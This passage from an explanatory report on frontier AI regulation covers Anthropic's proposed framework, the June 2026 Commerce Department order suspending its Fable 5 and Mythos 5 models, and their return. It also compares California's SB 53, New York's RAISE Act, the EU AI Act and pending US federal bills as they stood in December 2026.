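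Some of Anthropic's proposals go against its interests. Fines would grow with a company's worldwide revenue, and obeying the rules wouldn't protect it from lawsuits. Anthropic also wants Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passes a law at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures. Other proposals would benefit Anthropic, particularly a system for reporting rivals that distil its models. The best protection against self-interest is for someone else to write the final rules, and lawmakers need independent experts for that as much as a regulator does.

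The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* raises a related fear that focusing on who gets access leaves power with a few companies and draws money away from making computer systems harder to attack. The second half of Anthropic's framework does call for investment in defences against cyber and biological attacks, though governments would share the cost with companies.

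### The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The White House changed its position repeatedly after Mythos appeared. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested that models should have to be proven safe before release, as drugs are. By that evening the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had backed away from the idea, according to AEI's *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game*. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that relied on voluntary cooperation. *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, from the law firm Alston & Bird, notes that the order expressly disclaimed any power to license AI models.

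Ten days later the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from offering its two best models to foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and Amodei had published his essay two days earlier.

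The concern was a report that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the model had found only software flaws that weaker models could also find, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. The government didn't publish its evidence, so most of what outsiders know about the technique comes from Anthropic, which had the most to lose.

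The legal basis was also unclear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic Export Controls Directive* says it was probably a 2018 export law that lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. Officials had often used such letters to stop chip companies supplying particular Chinese customers, but never so broadly. Officials didn't explain why they had chosen Anthropic, so some people suspected a connection with its dispute with the Pentagon.

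Critics of Amodei thought he had brought this on himself. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes LeCun blaming Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". Policy analyst Adam Thierer said that Anthropic had invited controls but that the order was still a significant escalation. Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block models. But under the safeguards Anthropic had proposed, an agency would have needed a specific violation and would have had to treat equally capable models alike. In an emergency, it could have acted at once but would have needed a court's approval afterward.

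The FAA can also ground an aircraft overnight. But when it grounded the 737 MAX, it acted under a published law, gave its reasons, and later told airlines exactly which changes would let the aircraft fly again.

Anthropic negotiated the return of its models. It trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with officials on future models and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these promises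 or circumstances changed.

AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* concludes that the department "strong-armed" Anthropic into changing its safety measures. The precedent also affected competitors such as OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Altman said this wasn't quite the best process.

### The rules in December 2026

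No American law yet requires what Amodei proposed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, and that those that passed were more modest and resembled what companies already did. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety procedures, assess their frontier models and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar, and Illinois legislators passed their own bill in 2026.

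California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's proposed threshold. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so they apparently fall outside California's definition, even though some of them advanced the frontier.

The European Union's AI Act is closer to Amodei's proposal. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses *systemic risk*. Just Security explains this as a significant effect on the European market because of a model's reach or its possible harm to health, safety, rights or society. Developers have to test such models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

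| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Who tests the model | Can the government stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | The developer | No |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against new frontier models since August 2026 | The developer, and the European Commission if it chooses | Yes, it can restrict or withdraw a model |
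| US federal framework | Voluntary and unpublished | The government, for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Officially no |
| Anthropic's proposal | Not law | The developer, with an independent evaluator | Yes, within limits |

The White House finished its voluntary framework in August but hadn't released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) called the framework a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. After the June order, a developer may not feel free to decline a voluntary test.

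Members of Congress have drafted several AI bills. In July a bipartisan group introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. It would also replace the states' separate rules on catastrophic risk with a single national standard.

Senators were considering a stronger bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophes, and would let the government block unsafe ones unless a federal court overruled it. That would give the government the legal power Amodei asked for, but the bill would also override state AI laws, a step Anthropic accepts only in exchange for a strong federal regime. The negotiators hadn't published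 a text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests.
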